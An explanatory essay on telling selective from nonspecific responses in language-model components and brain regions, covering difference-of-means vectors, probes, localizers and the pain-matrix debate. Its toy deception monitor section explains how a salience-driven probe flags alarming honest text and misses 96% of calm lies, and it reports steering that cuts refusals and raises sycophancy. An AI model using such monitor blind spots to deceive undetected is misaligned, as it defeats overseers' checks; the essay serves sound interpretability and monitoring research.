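# Controlling for Nonspecific Activation When Attributing Behaviour to Model Components

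## What is nonspecific activation, and how can it pass for a selective response?

Nonspecific activation is activity in a brain area, or in part of an artificial neural network, that many different conditions produce because they share a feature, such as being surprising, alarming or effortful, or having the same format. Researchers routinely explain behaviour by pointing to a part that becomes more active when the behaviour occurs. If that part becomes just as active for unrelated reasons, the explanation is wrong, even if all the measurements are correct.

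Neuroscientists met this problem first, when inferring mental processes from brain activity, a step they call "reverse inference". Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. The primer *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out that learning, surprise and attention activate it too, so an active amygdala does not by itself show that a person is afraid. Similarly, early experiments showed that the anterior cingulate cortex responds to cognitive conflict, and many later papers took its activity as a sign of conflict. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, that inference failed once researchers found that physical or mental effort activates the same area without any conflict. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* observes that some brain structures are active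 in so many tasks that finding one of them active is weak evidence of which function is at work.

Researchers can easily draw the same inference about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. A researcher can record every number inside a model, compare deceptive answers with honest ones, and find a part that is more active during the deceptive ones. Deceptive answers tend to be alarming, so that part may respond to anything alarming rather than to deception specifically.

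### Activations, directions and the tools that use them

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or word fragment). The single number that one part of the network produces is also called an activation. Here, a "component" is any part to which someone attributes a behaviour, whether a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), a direction, or a learned feature.

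A direction needs a little geometry. Treat the list of numbers as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is then an arrow in that space, and an input's projection onto the arrow serves as a reading of how strongly some concept is present. The commonest recipe for finding the arrow is a difference of means:

v = (mean activation on positive examples) − (mean activation on negative examples)

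For a "deception direction", the positives would be deceptive texts and the negatives honest ones. The crudest version uses a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes and adopts, averages over many pairs. The negatives need not be neutral. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then subtracted the mean activation across emotions from each emotion's mean.

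Researchers can also find components with probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations to distinguish, for example, honest examples from deceptive ones. An SAE learns without labels to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Researchers then name each direction, called an "SAE feature", by looking at the texts that activate it.

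Unlike the observational methods above, steering intervenes by adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs. When Sofroniew and colleagues added their "blissful" vector at the words describing certain activities, the model's preference for those activities rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Ablation does the reverse, removing a component's contribution to see what changes. It can show that a neuron detects something very well but barely affects the model's predictions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a neuron that detects French text. Ablating it raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but the same kind of ablation in a model a hundred times larger raised it by 0.2%.

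### Sensitivity and specificity

A component responds selectively to a concept if it is both sensitive, meaning it responds when the concept is present, and specific, meaning it does not respond when the concept is absent. A component can have either property without the other.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, documented failures of sensitivity. For each SAE feature they collected fifteen texts that activated it, had a language model write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of the new ones activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with a clear interpretation, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation by the language model does not explain these failures, since human judges rated 79% of the non-activating texts as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for real examples.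 So a feature labelled "watermelon" may fail to activate on many texts about watermelons, although most features in the sample did well.

The "loving" vector of Sofroniew and colleagues shows the opposite failure. They wrote twelve prompts that each implied an emotion without naming it, including a thirtieth wedding anniversary, an eviction notice and a burglar at the door. The vectors mostly matched the intended emotions, which is evidence of selectivity, but all twelve prompts activated "loving". The researchers connect this with the model's tendency to reply with empathy, and if that is right, the vector is tracking that tendency. But anyone who had tested only the anniversary prompt would have concluded that the vector detects affection in the user's message.

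Three statistics recur in this literature. The false positive rate is the share of inputs without the concept on which a component still exceeds the chosen threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. All three depend on which negatives the researcher collected, as well as on the component.

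### A toy model

A component with two ingredients is enough to show how much the negatives matter:

activation = a × concept + b × salience + noise

Salience is how much a stimulus stands out or draws attention, whatever its content. The claim "this unit detects deception" means that a is large and b is close to zero. An example unit with invented scores has a resting level of 1.0, which cancels in every subtraction.

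| Text | Deception | Salience | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Bland and honest | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alarming and honest (a true report of a gas leak) | 0 | 1 | 2.9 |

The unit's response to deception is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 when compared with bland honest text, but 3.0 − 2.9 = 0.1 when compared with alarming honest text. The bland comparison measures a + b and the alarming comparison measures only a, so a is 0.1 and b is 1.9. Salience therefore accounts for 95% of the effect that a researcher using only the bland comparison would attribute to deception.

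Suppose also that scores within each kind of text follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing deceptive text with bland honest text then gives a Cohen's d of 4.0 and an AUROC above 0.99. Comparing it with alarming honest text gives a d of 0.2 and an AUROC of 0.56. A detection threshold of 2.0 flags 98% of the deceptive texts, but it also flags 2% of the bland honest texts and 96% of the alarming honest ones.

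Estimating a from the alarming comparison assumes that the gas leak is exactly as salient as the deceptive text. If the gas leak were about a quarter more salient than the deceptive text, a unit with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5 would produce the same three averages. A negative example that is too striking can therefore hide a selective response, and one that is too bland can make a unit look selective when it isn't.

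Skin conductance, a bodily sign of arousal (general alertness), provides a real example. *The machine can say it but cannot hear it* (2026) tested six emotional patterns, including an explosion and a miscarriage. Five of the six seemed to raise skin conductance compared with passive rest. Only the most perceptually salient patterns did so compared with a baseline that matched people's activity. The effect was clear for the explosion and more moderate for a panic and an aggressive bystander. The evidence favoured no effect for the miscarriage.

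Real components mix many more than two contributions. Shi and colleagues give a general form in which a reading along a direction is the sum of the intended signal, "cross-talk" from every other feature whose direction overlaps with it, and a residual. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which makes some overlap unavoidable.

A difference-of-means vector can go wrong even earlier, when it is constructed. If the positive examples are deceptive and alarming and the negative ones are neither, the subtraction returns the deception direction plus the salience direction. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 3. Relative to bland honest text, deceptive alarming text then scores 1² + 3² = 10 on the resulting vector, alarming honest text scores 9, and a calm lie scores 1. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) calls such vectors entangled.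 Topic, writing style and length can all enter the vector in the same way, according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), and some imbalance can remain even when researchers deliberately balance their examples.

### Four kinds of nonspecificity

"Salience" stood for everything unwanted in the toy model. In practice, the unwanted part can be any of four things, which researchers often conflate even though they need different tests.

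One source of nonspecific activation is a shared global signal, which rises and falls across much of a brain or a whole layer of a model at once. When alertness rises, nearly every component measured will correlate with whatever raised it. To test for this, researchers can estimate the shared signal, remove it, and check whether the component still responds. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar after noticing that factors unrelated to emotion sometimes affected their readings. They found the main axes of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts and removed them from their vectors. Their qualitative findings held with or without this step.

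A correlated surface cue, or confound, is a flaw in the examples. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that never recognised a contradiction. They built a steering vector from the difference between its successes and failures, and adding it on the failing problems raised accuracy to 100%. Succeeding on these problems was almost the same as answering "contradiction", so the vector had captured a preference for that answer, even though the result looked like repaired reasoning. The vector also cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on problems the model could already solve.

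A matched comparison exposes a confound by holding the cue fixed while the concept varies. Sofroniew and colleagues used a single sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain and changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous. Their emotion readings changed with the dose, so the wording can't have been responsible. However, a dangerous dose is also more alarming, so this comparison doesn't control for salience. Another check is to rerun the analysis on an untrained network. Shi and colleagues report that probes on an untrained chess network scored 0.89 at reading whether a player may still castle, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the game record.

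A component can also seem selective when it represents a broader concept that includes the claimed one, or at least extends well beyond it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found an "arousal" direction in three language models, where arousal means emotional intensity, from calm to activated. Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate on one benchmark from 20% to 86%. Raising it cut refusals on another from 87% to 5% and also made the model more sycophantic, or readier to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who had measured only refusals could easily have reported this as a refusal direction. Better data can remove a confound, but for a component like this it can only show how broad the concept is. The relevant test is whether the component also responds to other intense texts and affects other behaviours.

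The last kind arises only when researchers intervene. Adding any large vector disturbs a network, which may then refuse, ramble or change its answer regardless of what the vector represents. The control is to add a random vector of the same length, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) does. Passing this test doesn't settle the other three questions. Sun and colleagues steered with nine random directions and saw flat results, so disturbance alone doesn't explain their arousal effect, but the effect still isn't specific to refusal.

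### Why a nonspecific component can predict behaviour well

A nonspecific response can still detect deception accurately. When the honest texts are bland, deception and salience occur together, so measuring salience works as well as measuring deception. The toy unit catches 98% of deceptive texts even though it barely responds to deception. Causal tests don't establish that a response is selective either, since the arousal direction controls refusal very effectively. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that the internal signal a deception probe detects might be causally important or might be a by-product of the deception.

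Nonspecific activation is a problem for explanation because two explanations can fit the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan of a dead fish that seemed to show responses to human emotions, warns that explanations that fit equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. "Deception unit" and "alarm unit" make the same predictions for every deceptive text and every bland one in the example, but different predictions for the gas leak.

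A monitor that watches a model for deception will eventually see honest but alarming messages, like the one about the gas leak. Suppose it reads 1,000 messages, of which ten are deceptive and the rest are honest and bland. With its threshold at 2.0, the toy unit flags all ten deceptive messages and raises about 23 false alarms, a manageable number for a human reviewer. If 300 of the honest messages are alarming instead of bland, the false alarms rise to about 305. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found a similar weakness when it stress-tested real deception probes, which had high false positive rates on honest sarcasm, role-play and translation.

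The monitor's misses are harder to notice than its false alarms. Calm lies, which are deceptive but not salient, give the toy unit an average score of 1.1, and the monitor misses 96% of them. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because bland honest text scores 1.0.

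## Do brain areas linked to pain respond to pain or to anything salient?

When something painful touches the skin, brain scans usually show activity in the thalamus, the somatosensory cortices (which process touch), the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Neuroscientists often call these regions the "pain matrix". According to *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* (2019), many neuroscientists came to treat this activity as specific to pain because it appears consistently when people are in pain and often grows with the intensity of the pain they report. On that basis, some researchers concluded that patients in a minimally conscious state can feel pain, and others concluded that social rejection shares neural mechanisms with physical pain.

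A region that tracked only salience would be just as likely to respond consistently to pain, and more strongly to worse pain. This is because pain nearly always grabs attention, and severe pain grabs more of it than mild pain does.

### Taking the pain away

One way to separate the two explanations is to present stimuli that are salient but painless. In *A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the "pain matrix"*, Mouraux, Diukova and colleagues (2011) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to compare the brain's responses to painful stimuli, harmless touches, sounds and lights. fMRI measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. A response is specific to pain if only the painful stimuli produce it, specific to bodily sensation if only pain and touch produce it, and "multimodal" if all four produce it.

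Mouraux and colleagues found that most of the response to painful stimuli was multimodal and a small part was specific to bodily sensation. According to *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli*, the overlap covered the middle of the cingulate cortex, the insula, the thalamus and sensory cortex, and the signal there largely followed how salient people found each stimulus, whichever sense it reached. This correlation suggests that the shared activity reflects salience, because a region that responded to the four kinds of stimulus for unrelated reasons would not be expected to follow a single rating across all of them.

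In *The "pain matrix" in pain-free individuals*, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) scanned two people born with a rare inability to feel pain and four healthy volunteers of similar age while pricking them with a pin. Both groups showed the same patterns of activity, as Radiology Business reported in *The 'pain matrix' may only be peripherally related to pain*. Two people are enough to show that the pattern can occur in someone who feels no pain, though six are far too few to rule out a modest difference between the groups. Salience can explain the result, because a pinprick is still sudden and noticeable to people who feel no pain. The researchers call the pain-specific reading "logically flawed" and note that others had proposed the pattern as a biomarker for legal cases and drug discovery, in a passage quoted in NOI Group's *hard to ignore*.

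*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient with widespread damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain. The patient's pain was intact, and at times excessive, on measures that included self-report, facial expression and withdrawal. So these regions do not seem necessary for suffering from pain, though a single case can't rule out that the brain reorganised after the damage. The case also doesn't show whether the thalamus or the somatosensory cortices are necessary.

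### Reverse inference as a calculation

The disputed step is the reverse inference from the previous section. That pain reliably produces activity says little about how reliably activity indicates pain. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, showed how to calculate the second quantity from the first, using Bayes' rule:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) ÷ [P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)]

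Here P(process | active) is the probability that a mental process was going on, given that the region was active. P(process) is the prior, the probability one would have assigned to the process before seeing the scan. Researchers tend to forget P(active | no process), which is how often the region is active when the process is not going on.

Poldrack's example was the inference from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to language. He searched BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, for activity within a cube 20 mm wide in that area, and counted 3,222 experimental comparisons:

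| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. With a prior of 0.5, the probability of language given activity is

0.191 × 0.5 ÷ (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The odds rise from 1 to about 2.3. The ratio of the new odds to the old is called the Bayes factor, and it measures the strength of the evidence separately from the prior. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. So even activity in the textbook language area is only weak evidence that a person is processing language.

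The final probability depends heavily on the prior. Only 27% of the comparisons in the database concerned language. Starting from 0.27 instead of 0.5 leaves the Bayes factor unchanged but lowers the probability to 45% (166 ÷ 365), so most of the comparisons that activated Broca's area did not concern language.

The Bayes factor also depends on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a 4 mm cube at the same spot and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. Poldrack also warned that the database sorts experiments into coarse categories, such as "attention" or "language", which probably don't match how the mind is organised.

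### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate selective for pain?

In 2015 researchers argued publicly over whether the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), part of the pain matrix, is selective for pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, agreed that most claims about the dACC rested on the wrong conditional probability and tried to estimate the right one. They used Neurosynth, an automated database that links the words in published papers to the brain locations those papers report. At the time, it held 10,903 studies.

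They first confirmed that pain, executive control, conflict and salience all activate the dACC. Then they tested the reverse, whether activity at each of eight points along the dACC indicated any of these processes. Activity was significantly associated with the word "pain" at seven points, with "conflict" at one, and with "executive" or "salience" at none. The highest z-score for "pain", a measure of how unlikely the association would be by chance, was 11.98, while "salience" reached no more than 6.09 anywhere in the brain. Among the several hundred psychological terms in the database, "pain" ranked first at six of the eight points.

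Lieberman and Eisenberger also argued that earlier work had disagreed because many papers that claimed to report activity in the dACC had reported it in the supplementary motor area just above. Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, conceded in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015) that he had made this mistake in his own earlier paper. He added that Lieberman and Eisenberger had also made it in their influential 2003 study of social exclusion.

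Yarkoni rejected the main conclusion, however. A z-score depends on both the size of an association and the amount of data behind it, so a heavily studied topic can have a high z-score and a modest effect. When he ranked terms by estimated effect instead, "pain" often no longer came first. At one point in the dACC, "experiencing" scored 86%, "pain" 82% and "empathic" 81%. The main analysis also compared pain with only three alternatives, although the database contains more than 3,000 terms and other researchers had linked the dACC to fear, reward and autonomic control (the regulation of things like heart rate). In direct comparisons, Yarkoni found that pain activated the dACC more often than emotion or touch did, but he saw no clear difference between pain and salience, fear or autonomic control. He cautioned that these comparisons had little statistical power, so they can't show that the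 responses are equal.

He also objects that pain is easy to induce strongly in a scanner, whereas a typical emotion experiment shows people mildly unpleasant pictures. A database of such studies therefore compares intense pain with mild versions of everything else. Even ten thousand studies do not remove that imbalance if nearly all of them share it. The same imbalance made the toy unit in the previous section look like a deception detector.

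In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of one of the points Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain. Only 12% of the studies concerned pain, while half concerned cognition. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) reports from the same count that 19% concerned attention, 12% emotion, 12% memory, and 8% language.

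Most of the gap between the 82% and 12% figures from the same database comes from the prior. Neurosynth calculates its published probabilities as if every term appeared in half of all studies, but "pain" appears in about 3.5%, as Yarkoni explained in *Still not selective* (2015). A probability of 82% with a prior of 50% corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 4.6. Applying that factor to a prior of 3.5% gives about 14%. With the realistic prior, Yarkoni estimated the probability of "pain" at no more than 10% for most of the dACC. "Motor", which appears in about 18% of studies, was a much better guess there.

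Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Wager et al.*, defended the use of "fair priors". Their defence has merit because a low probability can reflect how seldom people study pain as well as how the region behaves. With a prior of 3.5%, even a region with a Bayes factor of 10 for pain would reach a probability of only 27%. The 12% figure therefore shows that dACC activity is a poor basis for diagnosing pain, but it does not by itself show that the region doesn't respond preferentially to pain. With fair priors, the main problem is the alternatives left out of the comparison, because a region that responds much more strongly to pain than to executive control could respond just as strongly to fear.

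In their response on that issue, which Yarkoni quotes at length, the authors distinguished two meanings of "selective". In the strong sense, only pain activates the region. They said they had meant only the weak sense, that pain activates it more reliably than the other terms of interest, and that they would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated" in the title. They had left out fear and autonomic control because they saw these as part of the same family of distress-related processes. Yarkoni replied that anyone could then call the dACC selective for fear by leaving out pain. His own definition requires a robust association with the claimed function, negligible associations with all readily available alternatives, and a fair effort to include the main candidates.

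I think Yarkoni's argument is stronger. If the region responds to distress, then pain is only one member of the broader category it responds to, which is the third kind of nonspecificity described earlier. Lieberman and Eisenberger themselves proposed that the dACC responds to a broader category, conflicts with goals that matter for survival, and cited studies in which hunger, thirst and breathlessness activated it.

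### Patterns across many regions

A brain region can respond to both pain and other salient events while the pattern of activity within and across regions still differs between them. Suppose pain produces responses of 3 and 1 in two voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain), and a loud noise produces 1 and 3. The average is 2 in both cases, but subtracting the second voxel's response from the first gives +2 for pain and −2 for noise.

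Tor Wager, the lead author of the letter against pain selectivity in the dACC, had introduced a measure of this kind, the neurologic pain signature, in 2013. It multiplies each voxel's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which is the same operation as projecting a language model's activations onto a direction. Defending the signature is consistent with rejecting the claim about the dACC, because the signature relies on information from many brain areas at once.

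Lieberman and Eisenberger made the fair objection to pattern methods that a classifier supports inferences only about the tasks it was tested on. Like the toy unit, it may succeed by tracking salience, so a pain signature needs testing on conditions that separate pain from what usually accompanies it.

Placebo treatments provide one such test, since they can reduce the pain people report without changing the stimulus. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) found that placebos had only very small effects on the signature, and concluded that placebos act through brain mechanisms largely independent of those that process incoming signals from the body. If that is right, expectation alone does not drive the signature, which supports its specificity. It also means that the signature can miss changes in the pain people feel, so it could mislead a doctor or lawyer who wanted to know how much someone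 was suffering.

The 2019 work on spatial patterns likewise looked for activity that *preferentially* reflects pain. This is a weaker claim than saying the activity reflects only pain, and it is more plausible because many of these regions also respond to touch, sound and light.

### Reward and punishment

Neuroscientists who study decisions face a similar problem. A neuron that fires when an animal expects juice might represent the value of the juice, or it might respond to anything important. Comparing juice with nothing can't distinguish these possibilities, because juice is both more valuable and more salient than nothing. Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*, describe solving this by adding a punishment, which is salient like a reward but has the opposite value.

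In the simplest case, reward has a value of +1 and punishment −1, both have a salience of 1, and a neutral outcome scores 0 on both. Then:

value part = (response to reward − response to punishment) ÷ 2

salience part = (response to reward + response to punishment) ÷ 2 − response to neutral

A pure value signal rises above neutral for reward and falls below it for punishment, while a pure salience signal rises for both. The exact formulas require reward and punishment to be equally salient, which is hard to guarantee. The direction of the change is more robust, because if the punishment is less salient than the reward, a pure salience signal will rise less for it but still won't fall below neutral.

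Roesch and Olson used this design with monkeys (reviewed by Bissonette and colleagues). Cues signalled whether success would earn one or three drops of juice, and whether failure would bring a time-out of one or eight seconds. The monkeys responded faster and made fewer errors when either the reward or the penalty was large, which confirmed that both mattered to them. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the average firing of 176 neurons was highest for the large reward and lowest for the large penalty, as expected of a value signal. In the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, the average firing of 135 neurons rose for both the large reward and the large penalty.

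Activity that rises for both could reflect salience, but it could also reflect motivation or a brain-wide increase in arousal. Roesch and Olson favoured motivation to move because the premotor activity lasted until the monkey responded and appeared in neurons tuned to the direction of the movement.

In a version of the experiment with rats, odours signalled a large reward, a small reward, or a small reward with a risk of bitter quinine. The activity of some neurons in the ventral striatum varied with value, and that of others varied with motivation. This matters for every imaging result in this section because an fMRI voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons and could easily contain both kinds. Suppose that half of a voxel's neurons respond to value (+1 for reward, −1 for punishment) and half to salience (+1 for both). The voxel's average is +1 for reward and 0 for punishment, so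 it would appear to respond only to reward, although none of its neurons responds that way.

The same could be true of pain. A voxel that responds to pinpricks, sounds and lights may contain some neurons that respond only to pinpricks, and Mouraux and colleagues' result is compatible with that. Animal research supports the possibility. Yarkoni cites work by Brent Vogt and colleagues that describes many pain-selective neurons in this part of the cingulate, alongside others that respond to harmless touch or to cues for fear. Wager and colleagues estimate that a small minority of the dACC's roughly 550 million neurons are pain-related. Reward also activates the dACC, which might suggest a salience signal, but Lieberman and Eisenberger found that the association with reward lay mostly at the front of the dACC and overlapped little with pain.

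So far, recordings from inside the brain have not shown that the insula responds specifically to pain. Discover's *The Myth of the Brain's Pain Matrix?* cites Liberati and colleagues (2016), who recorded electrical responses to painful stimuli directly from the human insula and found that they were not specific to pain. But these were local field potentials, which also sum over many cells, so single neurons could still respond specifically to pain.

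### What remains contested

Both sides of the cingulate dispute accept that things other than pain activate the dACC, and that parts of it show some preference for pain. This makes it fairly clear that activity in the pain matrix is not enough to conclude that an unresponsive patient is in pain, or that rejection and injury feel alike.

Researchers still disagree about what function these regions share and whether any measurable pattern tracks the experience of pain. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks* (2026) reviews evidence that the intensity of pain does not always scale with the response in these regions, and that novelty, expectation and attention strongly affect that response. The review favours explaining pain through interacting networks rather than a dedicated pain system. This is reasonable given the evidence, but it makes specificity harder to test because a network has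 many more possible patterns than a region.

In *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex*, Yao, Liu and colleagues hypothesise that the dACC helps people choose how to act when they face harm or error, a broader function that would explain the overlap. They scanned 23 healthy adults under threat of electric shock, during a demanding cognitive task and during painful heat, and analysed how activity in the dACC related to activity elsewhere in the brain. Testing the same people in all three conditions avoids Neurosynth's reliance on the words in different papers, though the conditions could still differ in salience.

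## What should a component's activity be compared with?

A single reading from a brain scanner or a model's activations means little, because neither scale has a natural zero. Researchers interpret a reading by subtracting one taken in another condition, called the contrastive baseline. A poor choice of baseline made the pain matrix look specific to pain, and the same mistake is just as easy to make with a language model.

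### Cognitive subtraction and pure insertion

Neuroscientists call this method cognitive subtraction. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* describes the crudest version, in which researchers scan people at rest, scan them again during a task, and attribute the difference to the mental process they are studying. But a task differs from rest in many other ways, such as seeing the stimulus, concentrating and pressing a button. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains that a better control task has the same inputs and movements as the task being studied, so that only the thinking in between differs.

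Suppose researchers want to find where the brain retrieves the names of objects. They scan people looking at pictures, scan them again naming the same pictures, and subtract the first scan from the second. The difference is the activity produced by retrieving names only if people look at a picture in the same way whether or not they have to name it. Friston and Price (2011), in *Modules and brain mapping*, call this assumption "pure insertion", meaning that researchers can add a process to a task without changing the existing processes or triggering new ones.

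If naming changes how the brain processes the picture, the total becomes L + N + I, where I is the interaction between the two processes, and the subtraction leaves N + I. In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), Karl Friston and colleagues argued that pure insertion does not hold in the brain, and ran an experiment to show it. They separately varied whether people saw recognisable objects and whether people had to name what they saw. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal cortex, an area low in the temporal lobe that helps to recognise objects, but it strongly changed that area's response to objects. A researcher comparing naming with viewing might therefore have concluded that the area retrieves names if the comparison used only objects, or that it plays no part in naming if the comparison used only colours.

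Their remedy was the factorial design, which tests every combination of two or more factors so that researchers can estimate N and I separately. By 2011, Friston and Price's unit had used only designs with at least two factors for nearly a decade.

### Why several control categories are better than one

A factorial design requires researchers to know which factors to cross. When they don't, they can compare the condition of interest with several controls, each of which rules out a different explanation.

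The classic example is the 1997 study in which Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun identified the fusiform face area. In 12 of 15 people, they found an area on the underside of the brain that was more active for faces than for common objects. That comparison leaves many explanations open. Faces contain particular patterns of light and dark, they belong to living things, and people pay more attention to them. So the researchers used the comparison only to locate the area in each person, a step now called a "localizer", and then measured the same area in new tests:

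- Intact two-tone faces produced a stronger response than scrambled ones, so patches of black and white were not enough.
- Faces produced a stronger response than houses, which also form a category of similar-looking things.
- Faces with the hair hidden produced a stronger response than human hands, so the area was not responding to any body part.
- The difference from hands remained when people had to match successive pictures, a task that demands attention to both.

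None of these controls is very convincing on its own. Hands may be less interesting than faces, for example, and houses aren't alive. But an alternative explanation has to account for all four results, and "anything that attracts attention" explains them poorly.

The controls didn't settle what the fusiform face area does. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result of appropriate expertise training* (2023) describes a rival view that the area serves visual expertise, and that faces activate it because nearly everyone is an expert on faces. Researchers have tested this by training people to recognise Greebles, a family of invented creatures. A response to Greebles after training would support the expertise view, but Greebles look somewhat like faces, so the control category contains some of the concept it was supposed to exclude.

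### Localizers for language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted a localizer that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of pronounceable non-words. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 non-word strings, each twelve items long, and measured every unit, meaning each number in each layer's output. Llama-3-8B has 131,072 units. For each unit, they computed a t-statistic, which is the difference between the average magnitudes for sentences and non-words divided by the uncertainty in that difference. They called the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics the model's language network.

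They then followed Kanwisher's approach and measured these units on new inputs. The units responded more to sentences than to scrambled words or sentences filled with nonsense words, and more to natural language than to arithmetic, C++ code or random characters. Randomly chosen units showed a different pattern. These results are good evidence of selectivity, because code and arithmetic are structured and meaningful too.

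Ablation gave a similar result. Across ten models, removing the top 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks with a Cohen's d of 0.8, while removing the same number of random units gave a d of 0.1. But the test can't show that the units serve only language, because a model without them can no longer understand its instructions and so fails every task given in words.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggested a nonspecific explanation. Some neurons have magnitudes up to 20 times those of others in the same layer. The localizer may tend to select them because they are large, and setting them to zero would wreck almost any ability. But a large unit still has to differ reliably between sentences and non-words to be selected, because multiplying its activations by 20 also multiplies the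 uncertainty by 20 and leaves its t-statistic unchanged. The concern about setting large units to zero is stronger, because randomly chosen units are nearly all of ordinary size and so make a poor control. A fairer control would remove units that are equally large but respond equally to sentences and non-words.

Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits, small sets of connections that can perform a task when the researchers corrupt everything else. In five models, they compared circuits for language tasks (grammar and vocabulary) with circuits for non-language tasks (reasoning, tracking objects and recalling facts). Two language circuits shared only slightly more connections (a median overlap of 0.15) than a language circuit and a non-language circuit did (0.11). But a circuit for one language task recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on another, compared with 1% to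 5% when the circuit and the task were of different kinds. Language seems partly separate from reasoning in these models, although it doesn't occupy one distinct network.

Localizers have done worse with more abstract abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for "theory of mind" units, which would help a model reason about what people believe, by comparing units' activity on ten stories about false beliefs with their activity on ten about outdated photographs. They looked for reasoning units by comparing activity on hard and easy sums. Removing the theory-of-mind units damaged the matching ability specifically in four of ten models, and removing the reasoning units did so in three.

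*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the most active 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than removing random units, and on a mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the units found by the arithmetic localizer also harmed theory-of-mind performance more than removing those found by the theory-of-mind localizer. The arithmetic localizer compares hard sums with easy ones, which differ in difficulty as well as in arithmetic, so it may have found units that matter for any demanding task, or units whose removal is disruptive in general.

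### What a difference of means contains

The difference-of-means vector is a subtraction too, and a little algebra shows what it keeps. Suppose that a layer's activations on a text x are a sum of contributions from attributes such as deception, salience, length and format:

h(x) = b + a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + … + noise

Here b is the resting level, aₖ(x) is how strongly the text has attribute k, and dₖ is that attribute's direction. Averaging over the positive and negative examples and subtracting gives

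v = (ā₁⁺ − ā₁⁻)d₁ + (ā₂⁺ − ā₂⁻)d₂ + … + averaged noise

where āₖ⁺ and āₖ⁻ are the average strengths of attribute k in the positive and negative sets. Every attribute enters v in proportion to how much its average differs between the two sets. An attribute disappears only if its averages are equal, and nothing in the formula gives special treatment to the attribute that the researcher had in mind. Collecting more examples reduces the noise but leaves the imbalance as it was.

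The formula also assumes that attributes add up, which is the assumption of pure insertion again. If a model represents an alarming lie as more than alarm plus deception, the combination adds an extra term, and balancing each attribute separately won't remove it.

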